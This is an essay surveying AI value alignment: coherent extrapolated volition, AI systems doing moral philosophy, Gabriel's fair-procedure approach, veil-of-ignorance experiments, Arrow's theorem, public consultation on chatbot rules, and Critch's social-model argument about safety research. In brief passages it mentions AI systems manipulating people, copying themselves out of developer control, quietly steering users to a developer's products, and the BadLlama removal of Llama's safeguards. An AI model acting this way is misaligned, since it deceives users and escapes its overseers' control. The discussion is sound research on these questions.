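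Later generations' confidence in their own values is poor evidence that those values are better. How they came to hold them is more useful evidence. It matters whether they learned something, whether the people who suffered under the old arrangements could speak, and whether anyone could dissent without punishment. Leaving moral questions to later generations is likely to turn out well if all three conditions are met, and people alive now have some influence over whether they will be.

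Whether a moral question can wait depends on the question. Nobody has to decide this century how many people should live in other galaxies, but if we postpone the question of how to treat farm animals, more of them die in the meantime. Someone also has to govern during the period of reflection. Suppose that period is meant to last ten thousand years, and a company wants to send settlers to another star next year. Keeping options open would require an institution that could stop the company. That institution would need enormous power, a very long term of office and some right to both, so a plan to postpone political questions must first settle who should hold that power and why.

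### Two groups that never agree

Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid this by asking everybody. Yudkowsky expects considerable agreement, since many quarrels rest on factual mistakes or on hatreds that people would rather not have. But he takes seriously the possibility that humanity splits into blocs of 80% and 20%.

Suppose this happens in a world of 100 people. In simulation, the system has given everyone the facts, extra time and each other's company. Eighty people, the owners, want a rule letting anyone with computing power use it as they like. The other 20, the guardians, want one exception, that nobody may create conscious beings in a computer to torment them. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same example. What must the designer have decided before the system can act?

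She must already have decided who counts, because no vote can settle who takes part in the first vote. If 70 such beings already exist and all of them side with the guardians, counting them turns the guardians' 80 to 20 defeat into a 90 to 80 win. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let them vote on whether to admit chimpanzees, and presumably others, in a later round. In this world, the owners would then be voting on whether to admit beings whose votes would defeat them.

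The designer must also have decided how to idealise people. Suppose half of the owners would come to pity the victims after five extra years of thought, but after fifty years in the company of other owners would have talked themselves out of it. The guardians then win by 60 to 40 if the designer stops the extrapolation at five years, and lose by 80 to 20 if she stops at fifty. Yudkowsky would let designers try more than one distance, within limits, as long as they look only for coherence. But designers looking for coherence would choose the fifty-year result here, because more people agree. The word "wiser" raises the same difficulty. One adviser would send Fred to study logic and another to church, and each would expect Fred to be grateful for the advice once he was wiser.

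Finally she needs a rule for the disagreement that is left.

| Rule | Result | What the designer takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Count heads | Owners win, 80 to 20 | Strength of feeling does not matter |
| Weight by strength, if guardians care five times as much | Guardians win, 100 to 80 | One person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's |
| Give each group its own territory | Torment continues among the owners | What happens elsewhere is not the guardians' business |
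| Act only on agreement | Existing law decides, or whoever builds the next system | The present situation is an acceptable default |

Separate territories would give the owners everything they want in this dispute, because the guardians object to torment wherever it happens. They might be the tolerant choice if the dispute were about how to live. Yudkowsky opposes starting with individual wishes for another reason. People could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back, so any mistake in the individual rules would be permanent.

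He acknowledges that he has not escaped these choices, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He refuses to add a bill of rights to protect the 20%, because he regards that as taking over the world and would expect to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. His safeguard is a possible "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Somebody would have to appoint this judge, and she would have to distinguish a truly horrific future from one that only seems strange to her, as our world would seem to an American of 1800.

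The case is not a decisive objection to the proposal. A designer who specifies a procedure imposes less than one who writes the owners' rule or the guardians' rule into the machine, and people who disagree about ethics could perhaps agree on the procedure. Yudkowsky also replies to critics that the system can correct the programmers' mistakes when it rewrites itself. That seems right for many mistakes, but it is much less reassuring for mistakes about who counts, because those excluded then depend on the goodwill of those included.

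Another problem is political. People have not consented to something just because idealised versions of them would agree to it, and they may be alarmed by what those versions want. Yudkowsky grants that the system would have "no moral authority" and says he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match its output, but the system's actions would still affect everyone.

### Asking AI systems to do the philosophy

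Building AI systems that are good at philosophy and asking them moral questions is a simpler plan than modeling billions of minds, which nobody knows how to do, or waiting ten thousand years, which few people would accept. Bentham's Bulldog (the pen name of Matthew Adelstein) defends this plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, written for the research group Forethought. He thinks there is maybe a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. Even if AI fell short of that, he thinks it would probably get closer to the right answers than humans do.

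He argues mainly by analogy with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced the ability to do philosophy only as part of general intelligence. Developers could aim at that ability directly, so they should be able to do at least as well. His impression is that current models are better at philosophy than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students, though he reports no test of this.

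One of his plans is a ladder. It is usually easier to recognise good philosophy than to produce it, so human philosophers could grade AI systems and train one slightly better than themselves. That system would grade the next, and so on upwards. The graders would mark skill in reasoning, and not whether they liked the conclusion. The trouble is that mistakes may add up. If each round had a 5% chance of rewarding something that only looks like good philosophy, and no later round could detect it, the chance of ten sound rounds in a row would be

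0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The 5% is only an illustration, and better checks between rounds would improve the odds, but nobody has measured the actual figure. Forethought's Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein, was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Adelstein concedes that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might deserve the same grade, in which case the ladder could lead to different moral conclusions.

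The other plan, from Carl Shulman, would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, some relying more on intuitions about particular cases and others on simple general principles. Developers would test them on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to the system that did best. This plan has the merit of using evidence, but two systems could do equally well on the tests and still disagree about whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. The test results would then give no reason to prefer either answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions, and he would place more trust in conclusions that different methods share. Such agreement helps if the systems are independent, but systems that learned from much the same human writing could also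 share its errors.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, thinks there is a deeper difficulty. People can check a proof line by line and wait to see whether a prediction comes true, but they have no comparable account of what makes philosophical reasoning good. Dai calls the study of this question metaphilosophy. *What is "metaphilosophy" and how does it relate to AI safety?* summarises his concern that an AI system could hold bad assumptions about ethics, infinity or how to make decisions and still be competent enough in practical matters to cause a disaster. He would like people to understand philosophy well enough to write down a method for making progress in it, and then build a system whose reasoning they can inspect.

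Progress towards such a method looks slow. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* offers "the study of confusing questions" as one definition of philosophy. This is a reasonable start, but it doesn't distinguish questions that stop being confusing because somebody has answered them from those that stop because everyone has got used to a bad answer. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that the concept is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will arrive at it.

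Dai's objection shows that people could not certify an AI philosopher in advance. AI systems might still be good philosophers, since humans made some progress without a theory of how they did it. How much the lack of certification matters depends on what people let the AI do. An AI that writes essays others can criticise may be no more dangerous than a human philosopher, but if it makes decisions that nobody can reverse, people are relying on a method they don't know how to check. In a Forethought interview, Adelstein discussed whether humans should be able to take back control after handing over decisions. Anyone who accepts Dai's objection has a strong reason to keep that option.

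Dai (2025) adds an argument about incentives in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure to them or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well release one whose problems they can't see. Suppose the last legible problem and an illegible one would each take three years to fix. If extra researchers fix the legible problem in one year, the company releases its system two years earlier, with the illegible problem unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may have low or even negative value, and that making illegible problems legible is the most valuable thing to do.

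Dai's argument depends on whether leaders actually wait for visible problems to be fixed. Several commenters doubted that they do, and one noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company xAI about a week after a scandal in which its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders never wait, fixing a visible problem makes the system safer without reducing the time left for other problems. If they sometimes wait, Dai's argument has some force, but how much depends on how companies and governments behave, which technical work can't settle. Dai also reports Paul Christiano's counterargument that researchers may have to solve visible problems in current models before they can solve obscure ones in later models. Dai replies by asking whether there are even more obscure problems that would be better to work on.

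The argument is uncomfortable for deferral because Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists philosophical competence among the obscure problems. Customers complain when a model gives wrong answers about tax, but few would notice if it reasoned badly about whether digital minds can suffer, so a company might sell an incompetent moral adviser without knowing it. Dai hopes that future AI advisers could make such problems clear to leaders, but admits that this again raises the question of whether the advisers are competent.

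### What cannot wait

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful and tries to say which questions people can safely postpone. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, though he writes here only for himself. He sees philosophy largely as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have practices and intuitions about honesty, and when they meet a case that these do not clearly cover, they adjust their principles and judgements until the two fit. AI systems will meet such cases constantly, because they will know and do things that no human has.

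There may be no single correct way to make these adjustments, so Carlsmith wants systems to make them in ways that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like philosophy". A sufficiently advanced system will probably be able to work out how humans would extend their concepts, just as a good novelist can work out what a character would say. Making the system disposed to reason that way itself is harder. Carlsmith accepts that different people would reflect in different ways, so it remains open whose philosophy the system should follow, much as it did for the owners and the guardians.

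Carlsmith thinks that most of these questions can wait. People don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI system should not kill everyone or copy itself out of its developer's control. They often get moral questions wrong, usually without disaster, and they can make the next few decisions well without knowing where those decisions will eventually lead. He would first build systems that avoid such obvious disasters and then use them to help with the harder questions.

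His exception is manipulation. People have only a rough idea of where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but an emotional speech may or may not be. A very capable system might be able to predict exactly how a person would respond to anything it said. It could not always rely on asking the person what counts as manipulation, since the system might be able to predict which wording would get a yes and which a no. This problem arises early, because the systems that help people with the harder questions will be able to manipulate them.

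Carlsmith suggests training AI systems to do philosophy well by collecting examples of people reasoning well about real cases as they arise, drawing on the best human judges, and using AI to help evaluate work that humans can't assess alone. He also proposes letting systems reflect on their own values in a safely contained setting and studying the values they arrive at. Testing remains difficult because moral judgments can't be checked against outcomes the way forecasts can. Researchers can reword a dilemma to see whether a system's answer changes, or count contradictions, as Pokharel and colleagues did with rankings, but a system with perfectly consistent and terrible moral views would pass both tests.

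Manipulation is a problem for every form of deferral, including those that leave the thinking to people. A later generation's conclusions deserve trust because they will have thought more, and had better information, than people now. That reason no longer holds if AI systems have meanwhile steered them towards the views that were easiest to produce, or that suited a company, and they might have no way of noticing. So somebody has to work out fairly soon which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. This is partly a question for moral philosophy, and engineers need at least a provisional answer before they build the systems that are supposed to help with the remaining moral questions.

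## Fair procedures in place of a true moral theory

Engineers who need a provisional answer about manipulation, or about whom to house first, will find that people disagree. If the answer is chosen fairly, even people who think it mistaken have some reason to accept it. Gabriel recommends looking for a fair way to choose rather than continuing to look for the correct answer, and describes the problem of selecting values for AI as "political not metaphysical".

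Gabriel's argument starts from the fact that people hold reasonable but contrasting beliefs about how to live, which the philosopher John Rawls called "the fact of reasonable pluralism". Even someone who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning. If she built it into a powerful AI system, she would impose her values on people who reject them, which he thinks could lead to domination. He concludes that designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about morality.

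Few people would deny that moral disagreement lasts, but calling it "reasonable" is harder to defend, because that decides whose objections count. A slaveholder can also complain that abolitionists are imposing their values on him. Gabriel could answer that all the procedures he considers start by treating people as free and equal, which the slaveholder refuses to do. But freedom and equality are moral ideas, so a fair procedure still needs some moral theory, though one that is smaller and more widely shared than a full account of right and wrong.

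The imposition also matters more in some cases than in others. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's opinions can stop using it, but a homeless person usually has only one housing agency to apply to. Gabriel accepts that weak systems may not need anyone's endorsement, but thinks that systems making decisions for a whole country may need it.

### Principles that people already share

One way to find fair principles is to look for those that people already endorse for different reasons. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus, and Gabriel's main candidate for it is human rights. Some people support human rights because they think human life is sacred, some because they see rights as part of a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have tended to reduce harm. They can all object to an AI system that helps a government torture prisoners without agreeing on why torture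 is wrong.

Gabriel wants this consensus to be global. A society's own principles might be oppressive, decent societies conflict partly because their principles differ, and a technology like the internet carries the same design choices across borders. But principles with wider agreement tend to give less guidance. Rights against being harmed have broad support, but they are little help to a housing agency deciding who should get the next vacant home. A right to housing would give the agency a clearer aim, but fewer people accept it, and it still wouldn't determine which of two applicants should get a flat.

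Something similar happened when companies and governments began writing principles for AI. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 such documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them. Two people can both favour fairness, for example, while one means that a system should not be biased and the other means that its benefits should reach the poor. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded in 2020 that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI might be premature.

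### Choosing without knowing your place

Another approach is to look for principles that people would agree on if nobody could tilt them in their own favour. Rawls imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know neither their position in society nor their own moral beliefs. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe, would rule out uses that benefit nobody, and would perhaps want to keep some human control. He suggests, more tentatively, that they might also require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off.

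He has reason to be, because theorists disagree about what such people would choose. Suppose an AI system could help four farmers by following one of two plans. Under the first they harvest 4, 5, 6 and 7 tonnes, and under the second 2, 4, 9 and 13. Rawls predicted that people who did not know which farmer they were would look at the worst outcome, and so prefer the first plan, which guarantees everyone at least 4 tonnes. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall harvest, and so prefer the second, which averages 7 tonnes rather than 5.5. The veil therefore removes favouritism without settling how much extra weight the worst-off should get.

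Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues tested which principles people choose for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023). Across five studies, they placed each of 2,508 online participants in a group of four that harvested trees for money with the assistant's help. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants thought they were people. The players' fields differed in how many trees they had. Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

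In the first study, not knowing multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 9.3, but this estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger, preregistered studies are a better guide to the size of the effect. In those, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high.

The researchers then assigned participants a field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known. People who had chosen the largest total harvest showed no such difference, with 29% and 33% respectively keeping to it. These results give some support to Rawls's prediction that people would go on endorsing choices they made behind the veil.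 However, the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle.

Weidinger and colleagues think that the veil works by making people consider fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness accounted for about half of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying choices they had made on other grounds. In the last study, the researchers relabelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results. The veil's effect on choices was then no longer statistically significant. The researchers infer that people need a description in words before they reason morally about a principle, but 235 participants may also have been too few to detect a modest effect.

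The researchers list further limits. They offered only two principles, although earlier experiments found support for a mixture in which everyone gets a guaranteed minimum and the group then maximises the total. All participants in the first four studies lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers also told PsyPost, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), that it is still an open question how to run a fair and inclusive process for choosing values.

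A deeper limit is that the experiment hid people's positions but not their moral beliefs. Everyone agreed that trees were worth having and only had to decide who should get help. Reasonable pluralism concerns conflicts over values. Two people who disagree about whether an AI system should discuss assisted suicide, for example, will still disagree after they forget their incomes. Rawls's imaginary veil also hides people's moral convictions, but no experimenter can make people forget them. The evidence therefore supports the veil as a remedy for self-interest, but gives little indication of whether it can help with disagreement over values.

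*Unit 5*, an Oklahoma State University textbook chapter on justice, discusses the objection that the veil abstracts too much from real life. Its author accepts part of the objection but thinks the veil still helps people notice how their own concerns bias them. This suggests that the housing agency should use the veil alongside the facts about Los Angeles, including how past discrimination shaped the records.

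### When majorities go round in circles

Gabriel's remaining approach is to combine people's views without requiring them to agree. Social choice theory is the study of rules for doing this, such as voting systems. Suppose a city wants its residents to choose the rule an AI system will use to recommend households for vacant homes. The candidates are greatest need first, greatest benefit first, and longest wait first. The residents fall into three equal groups.

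| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Need | Benefit | Wait |
| B | Benefit | Wait | Need |
| C | Wait | Need | Benefit |

All three rankings make sense. Group A cares about how people's lives go and puts the worst off first. Group B wants the homes to do the most good and thinks that scoring people by need encourages them to exaggerate. Group C most trusts a simple queue and least trusts a computer's predictions about who would benefit.

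If the residents vote on two rules at a time, need beats benefit, because groups A and C prefer it. Benefit beats waiting time, because A and B prefer it. But waiting time beats need, because B and C prefer it. Whichever rule the city adopts, two thirds of its residents would prefer one particular alternative. On the consistency score that Pokharel and colleagues used for language models, each resident's preferences score a perfect 1, while the majority's preferences score 0.

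The order of voting then decides the result. If the council first votes between need and benefit, and then between the winner and waiting time, waiting time wins. If it starts with benefit and waiting time, need wins. If it starts with waiting time and need, benefit wins. An official who knew the rankings could get any of the three rules adopted in an apparently democratic way by choosing the order of the votes.

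The Marquis de Condorcet noticed such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved something more general. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two. Take any rule that turns the voters' rankings into a single group ranking, which must cover all the options and contain no circles. Arrow showed that no such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

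- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *The Pareto condition*: if everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how individuals rank X against Y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single voter whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's.

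Majority voting on pairs meets the four conditions but can produce a circle. Other systems avoid circles by giving up a condition. A points system, for example, breaks the independence condition. Suppose the city awards two points for a first place and one for a second, and the groups now have 40, 35 and 25 members. Benefit wins with 110 points, ahead of need with 105 and waiting time with 85. If waiting time then drops out, need beats benefit by 65 votes to 35, although nobody has changed her mind about either.

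Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect all-purpose formula for combining individual rankings into a collective one, including any formula built into an AI system. It doesn't show that voting is pointless or that cycles are common. If the options lie along one line, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite, majority voting always has a stable winner (with an odd number of voters, it is the favourite of the person in the middle). Rankings also leave out how much people care. A rule that takes this into account can escape the theorem, but someone then has to compare how strongly different people feel, as the designer had to for the owners and the guardians.

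Gabriel distinguishes two uses of social choice. First, an AI system could continuously collect people's preferences and combine them into decisions. He sees formidable obstacles to this because the system would depend on a formula at every step. Second, people could discuss and vote on the principles that govern the system and let it work out minor matters within them. The paradoxes can still arise, but people can see what went wrong, argue about it, and vote again. A vote can also give a principle *legitimacy*, meaning that people have actively endorsed it and not merely that good arguments support it. Voting differs in this respect from coherent extrapolated volition, which consults idealised versions of people, and from the veil of ignorance, where the agreement is hypothetical.

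### Fairness among everyone a system affects

*A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel and Keeling, 2025) uses these ideas to define alignment. It criticises two popular definitions as incomplete, namely that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a tenant with unpaid rent asks an assistant to help her persuade a new landlord that she is reliable. Her intention is clear, but following it may be unfair to the landlord. Helping her may also conflict with avoiding harm to him, and telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless does not determine how to weigh the two.

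They also argue that both answers have the wrong kind of justification. People affected by an AI system are entitled to reasons they could accept despite their different values, and the fact that a system did what its user intended does not give the landlord such a reason. Gabriel and Keeling conclude that a system should align with principles that result from fair processes, and that these principles can vary with the setting.

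Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, had already described alignment as a relation among four parties: the AI agent, its user, its developer and society. This helps identify failures that a definition based on one operator would miss. An assistant that quietly steers its user towards the developer's other products might be doing what the developer intended, but it would still be treating the user's claims unfairly.

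Treating claims fairly requires some view of how strong they are. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that builds on Gabriel's 2020 paper, addresses this problem using the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This can be a reason for using chance. If one household's claim to a home were three times as strong as another's, a lottery might give them chances of 75% and 25%, whereas a ranking would give the home to the first household every time. But someone has to decide that the claim is three times as strong, and if everyone votes on this, people with weak claims can outvote people with strong ones.

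A fair procedure does not solve the problems on LaCroix's other two axes, objectives and information. Razeghi (2026) also points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that when people use a set of principles to judge which of two answers is better, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases. Somebody must then interpret them. Countries have courts for this, with appeals and published reasons. In an AI system, much of the interpretation happens in training and becomes visible only in the answers the system gives once people use it. Razeghi concludes that checking a model's judgement on a fixed collection of texts can miss failures of interpretation. A fair procedure for choosing principles would therefore also need a way to check how the system interprets them.

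### Asking the public

Companies have tried parts of this. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements and can add their own. Staff then combined the statements and votes into a written constitution and used it to train a model with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's existing method.

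*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares this model with one that followed principles written at Anthropic. The model with the public's principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Opinion among the participants was also not very polarised. The exercise showed that a company can put publicly chosen principles into a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that people agree, because broad statements are easy to support, as the 84 ethics documents showed, and the staff had to turn overlapping statements into a single text. If one participant writes that AI should treat everyone the same and another that it should make up for past discrimination, an editor who files both under "fairness" hides a disagreement that will come up again when the model is used.

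In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey that compared the views of more than 1,000 people worldwide with the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Their views largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they did not. The news site LLMBase put the agreement at 80% and said that participants came from more than 50 countries. High agreement is reassuring, but an average could conceal a minority that disagreed about everything important to it. OpenAI also decided which disagreements would lead to changes.

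A later exercise asked the public what the law should require of companies, rather than how a particular model should behave. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). They discussed proposals in a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, and the organisers compared them with control groups. Unlike a survey, this design can show whether discussion changes people's minds.

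In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, about fifty times as many people as took part in the 2023 exercise. When Anthropic published the results in June 2026, 48% of respondents had put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, and 64% feared that it would put people out of work. The survey collected hopes and fears, whereas participants in the 2023 exercise proposed rules and voted on them. A developer who knows that most people fear losing work still does not know what a model should do when an employer asks it to plan redundancies.

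### Are preferences the right thing to count?

These exercises and reinforcement learning from human feedback all begin with what people prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences represent values badly. Suppose two people both prefer that a chatbot refuse to reveal a neighbour's address, one because they care about privacy and the other only because they dislike the person asking. Their recorded choices are identical, so a model trained on those choices can't reliably infer their reasons, but the two people would want different things if a court officer asked for the address.

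Some values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale. A woman who can't decide between a career abroad and caring for her father need not think the two equally good. If she did, a slightly higher salary should settle the choice, but it may leave her as torn as before. A training method that turns every comparison into a score has no natural way to represent this kind of indecision.

Gabriel has related worries that people want things that harm them, have preferences about how others should live, and often learn to want little when they have had little. For example, a housing system that gave people what they asked for might favour applicants who had not learned to lower their expectations.

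Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people concerned. Teaching notes from Stanford University present this as an alternative target for alignment. Similarly, people expect a nurse to follow the standards of nursing rather than simply do whatever the patient or the hospital wants.

Defenders of preferences rightly reply that the people negotiating those standards will disagree and at some point have to vote, which means stating preferences between standards. Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings too. Nobody can do without preferences at the last stage, but it doesn't follow that a record of clicks is as good a starting point as a discussion in which people give reasons, hear objections and change their minds. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a method that draws a constitution from people's stated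 reasons and values, and survey participants preferred the result. That is encouraging, although the test itself relied on preferences.

### Who gave the company the right?

A company might consult widely, record people's reasons carefully and adopt an excellent rule, and still have no right to impose it. The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that power exercised through computing systems must be justified in what it is for, how people exercise it, and who holds it. Consultation mostly helps with the first two. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025), who belong to Lazar's research group, make a related argument that governing by AI is acceptable only if everyone affected has good reason to accept its decisions. They see why it is tempting, since the police can't supervise every vehicle on the road and an AI system practically could. They examine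 crowdsourced moral judgements, reinforcement learning from human feedback and Constitutional AI, and conclude that none makes a morally controversial decision legitimate.

The way companies currently choose values for their AI systems gives this objection some force. According to Lawfare, a handful of employees shape the leading systems through opaque internal processes. A citizen whom a company consults can't make it follow her advice, appeal if it doesn't, or remove the people who ignored her. Gabriel and Ghazavi connect the legitimacy of principles with recognising people's right to speak, which is a good start but doesn't give people the right to decide.

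Companies can reply that they do not govern anyone. A publisher, for example, chooses its editorial line without an election, and readers who dislike it go elsewhere. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute among Rawls's readers about which institutions his principles of justice cover. Some apply the principles only to institutions that can legally coerce people, which would exclude private companies. Others consider how profoundly an institution affects people's lives. Gabriel has since argued that norms of justice do apply to AI in certain public contexts, where it must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and attend to the worst-off.

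The companies' reply works for a chatbot with many competitors but not for a system that decides who gets a home. It weakens as a few companies' models spread through schools, hospitals and public offices, because people find it harder to go elsewhere. In those settings, the right to decide would have to come from a law that an elected body could change. A representative sample of citizens could still take part. Juries are small and unelected, but they have authority because the law gives it to them. No law gave similar authority to the 1,000 people who voted on Anthropic's rules in 2023.

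Companies must still choose principles in the meantime, and they will probably choose better if they consult the public. Lawfare suggests that published constitutions could also give outsiders specific rules to contest. Citizens can read a published rule and campaign against it, which they could not do when the rule was only implicit in how people rated a model's answers.

### What has to be settled first

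Technical safety research does not have to wait for fair procedures. Anthropic's engineers had developed Constitutional AI before the company asked the public for principles. If they had waited for a fair procedure, they would have had no way to use its result. People also need technical findings to choose well. For example, residents can hardly compare three housing rules unless someone can tell them what a model trained on each would do.

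This changes when someone is about to use a system on people who can't refuse it. A city that switches on its housing system has adopted a rule for ranking households, whether or not anyone discussed it. By then the city needs at least an interim agreement on the rule and on who may change it. The system also needs to be able to learn a different rule, so that residents can vote to change the rule if they later decide it was a moral mistake.

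## Does safety research help whoever uses it?

Suppose a city uses an AI system to rank households for housing. If residents vote to change the ranking, the city needs a method that alters one of the system's values and leaves the others alone. A mayor who wants to move his supporters up the list needs the same method. Inventing it would be progress on alignment in either case, but whether homeless people benefit depends on who uses it.

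Many people who go into technical safety research would like to avoid this kind of worry. They want a subject that is sure to help, so that they can leave company ethics and geopolitics to others. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) that no such subject exists. His argument concerns what people do with research results. (*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends a different claim, that safety itself belongs to a technology and its institutions together.)

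### The argument in four steps

Critch wrote the post as a list of myths and corrections, but its main argument fits into four steps:

1. People can misuse any technical advance in AI safety or alignment.
2. Whether an advance helps or harms humanity depends on who receives it and what they do with it.
3. So no technical field is helpful in itself, whatever the state of the world.
4. So a researcher who wants to help needs a *social model*, an explicit account of who will use her results, for what, and under which incentives.

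He supports the first step with examples. An obedient AI system will write code for someone who is building an unsafe one. A truthful system will answer that person's questions correctly. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, helps developers understand their models, so they build them faster and may intensify a race with their competitors.

On its own, this step doesn't establish much, because people can misuse almost anything. One commenter parodied the post by announcing that ball bearings aren't perfect spheres. Every useful generalisation is approximate, so it only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. If people misused interpretability tools about as often as they misuse seat belts, a researcher could reasonably ignore the possibility.

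Safety research can also cause harm without misuse or bad intent. Critch claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner. Companies quickly adopt any method that makes AI do what people want, because customers prefer the resulting product and the company's own engineers get more done with it. But he doesn't think sooner is always worse. If computing power piles up for years before someone learns how to build very capable AI, the change could be more abrupt. So a researcher can't tell whether her work helps by asking whether it counts as "safety" or "capabilities", or whether it brings powerful AI sooner.

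An exchange under the post illustrates the second step. One commenter agreed with most of it but wanted to exempt work that makes people take safety more seriously, such as BadLlama, which showed that people could get round the safeguards on Meta's Llama model. Another replied that BadLlama does good because its results are public. If only a shady company had them, the same technique would just be a way to remove safeguards. The technical content is identical in both cases, as Critch's argument requires.

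The move from the third step to the fourth is less secure, because it requires both that a researcher would do something different if she had a social model and that nobody else could supply one. The first condition often holds, since she could choose another topic, publish less, or show her results to a regulator first. But someone else can often supply the model. A chemist who works on vaccines can leave the question of who should get them to epidemiologists, and a safety researcher might similarly rely on a colleague who studies companies. Still, it seems right that somebody who influences the choice of work should have such a model. Critch also asks for less than step four, since he mainly hopes that more technical staff will form explicit models.

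### A safer method and more accidents

A real safety improvement could do harm even if nobody misuses it. Suppose a company runs 100 AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing an accident in a year. Researchers then find a method that halves the chance. Customers trust the improved systems more, and the company triples the number in use. The expected number of accidents rises from 1 a year to 1.5.

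| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of an accident per system | 1% | 0.5% |
| Expected accidents per year | 1 | 1.5 |

The expected number of accidents is the number of systems multiplied by the chance that each one has an accident. If a safety method halves that chance but deployment more than doubles, the public can expect more accidents even though each customer has a safer system than before.

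The result depends on several assumptions, and the one about deployment matters most. Critch had made a strong version of it in a 2020 essay that rated research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions low. He expected companies to release a system once it reached a certain level of reliability, so better research would bring the release date forward and hardly change how reliable the system is at release. Paul Christiano suggested that companies instead weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a company releases a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to ten. Better reliability research would then let it release a more reliable but slower product, and the public would get some of the benefit. Critch confirmed that he was assuming something close to a fixed threshold, because he thought reliability dominates real decisions about deployment.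 Neither offered data, but economists could study how firms make such decisions in existing industries.

The table also assumes that the method caused the expansion. A reader of the 2024 post doubted this sort of assumption, arguing that without safety researchers companies would still find commercial ways to make their systems behave, though less general ones. If the company would have grown to 300 systems without the method, with the accident rate still at 1%, it would have had three accidents a year, and the method would have prevented half of them.

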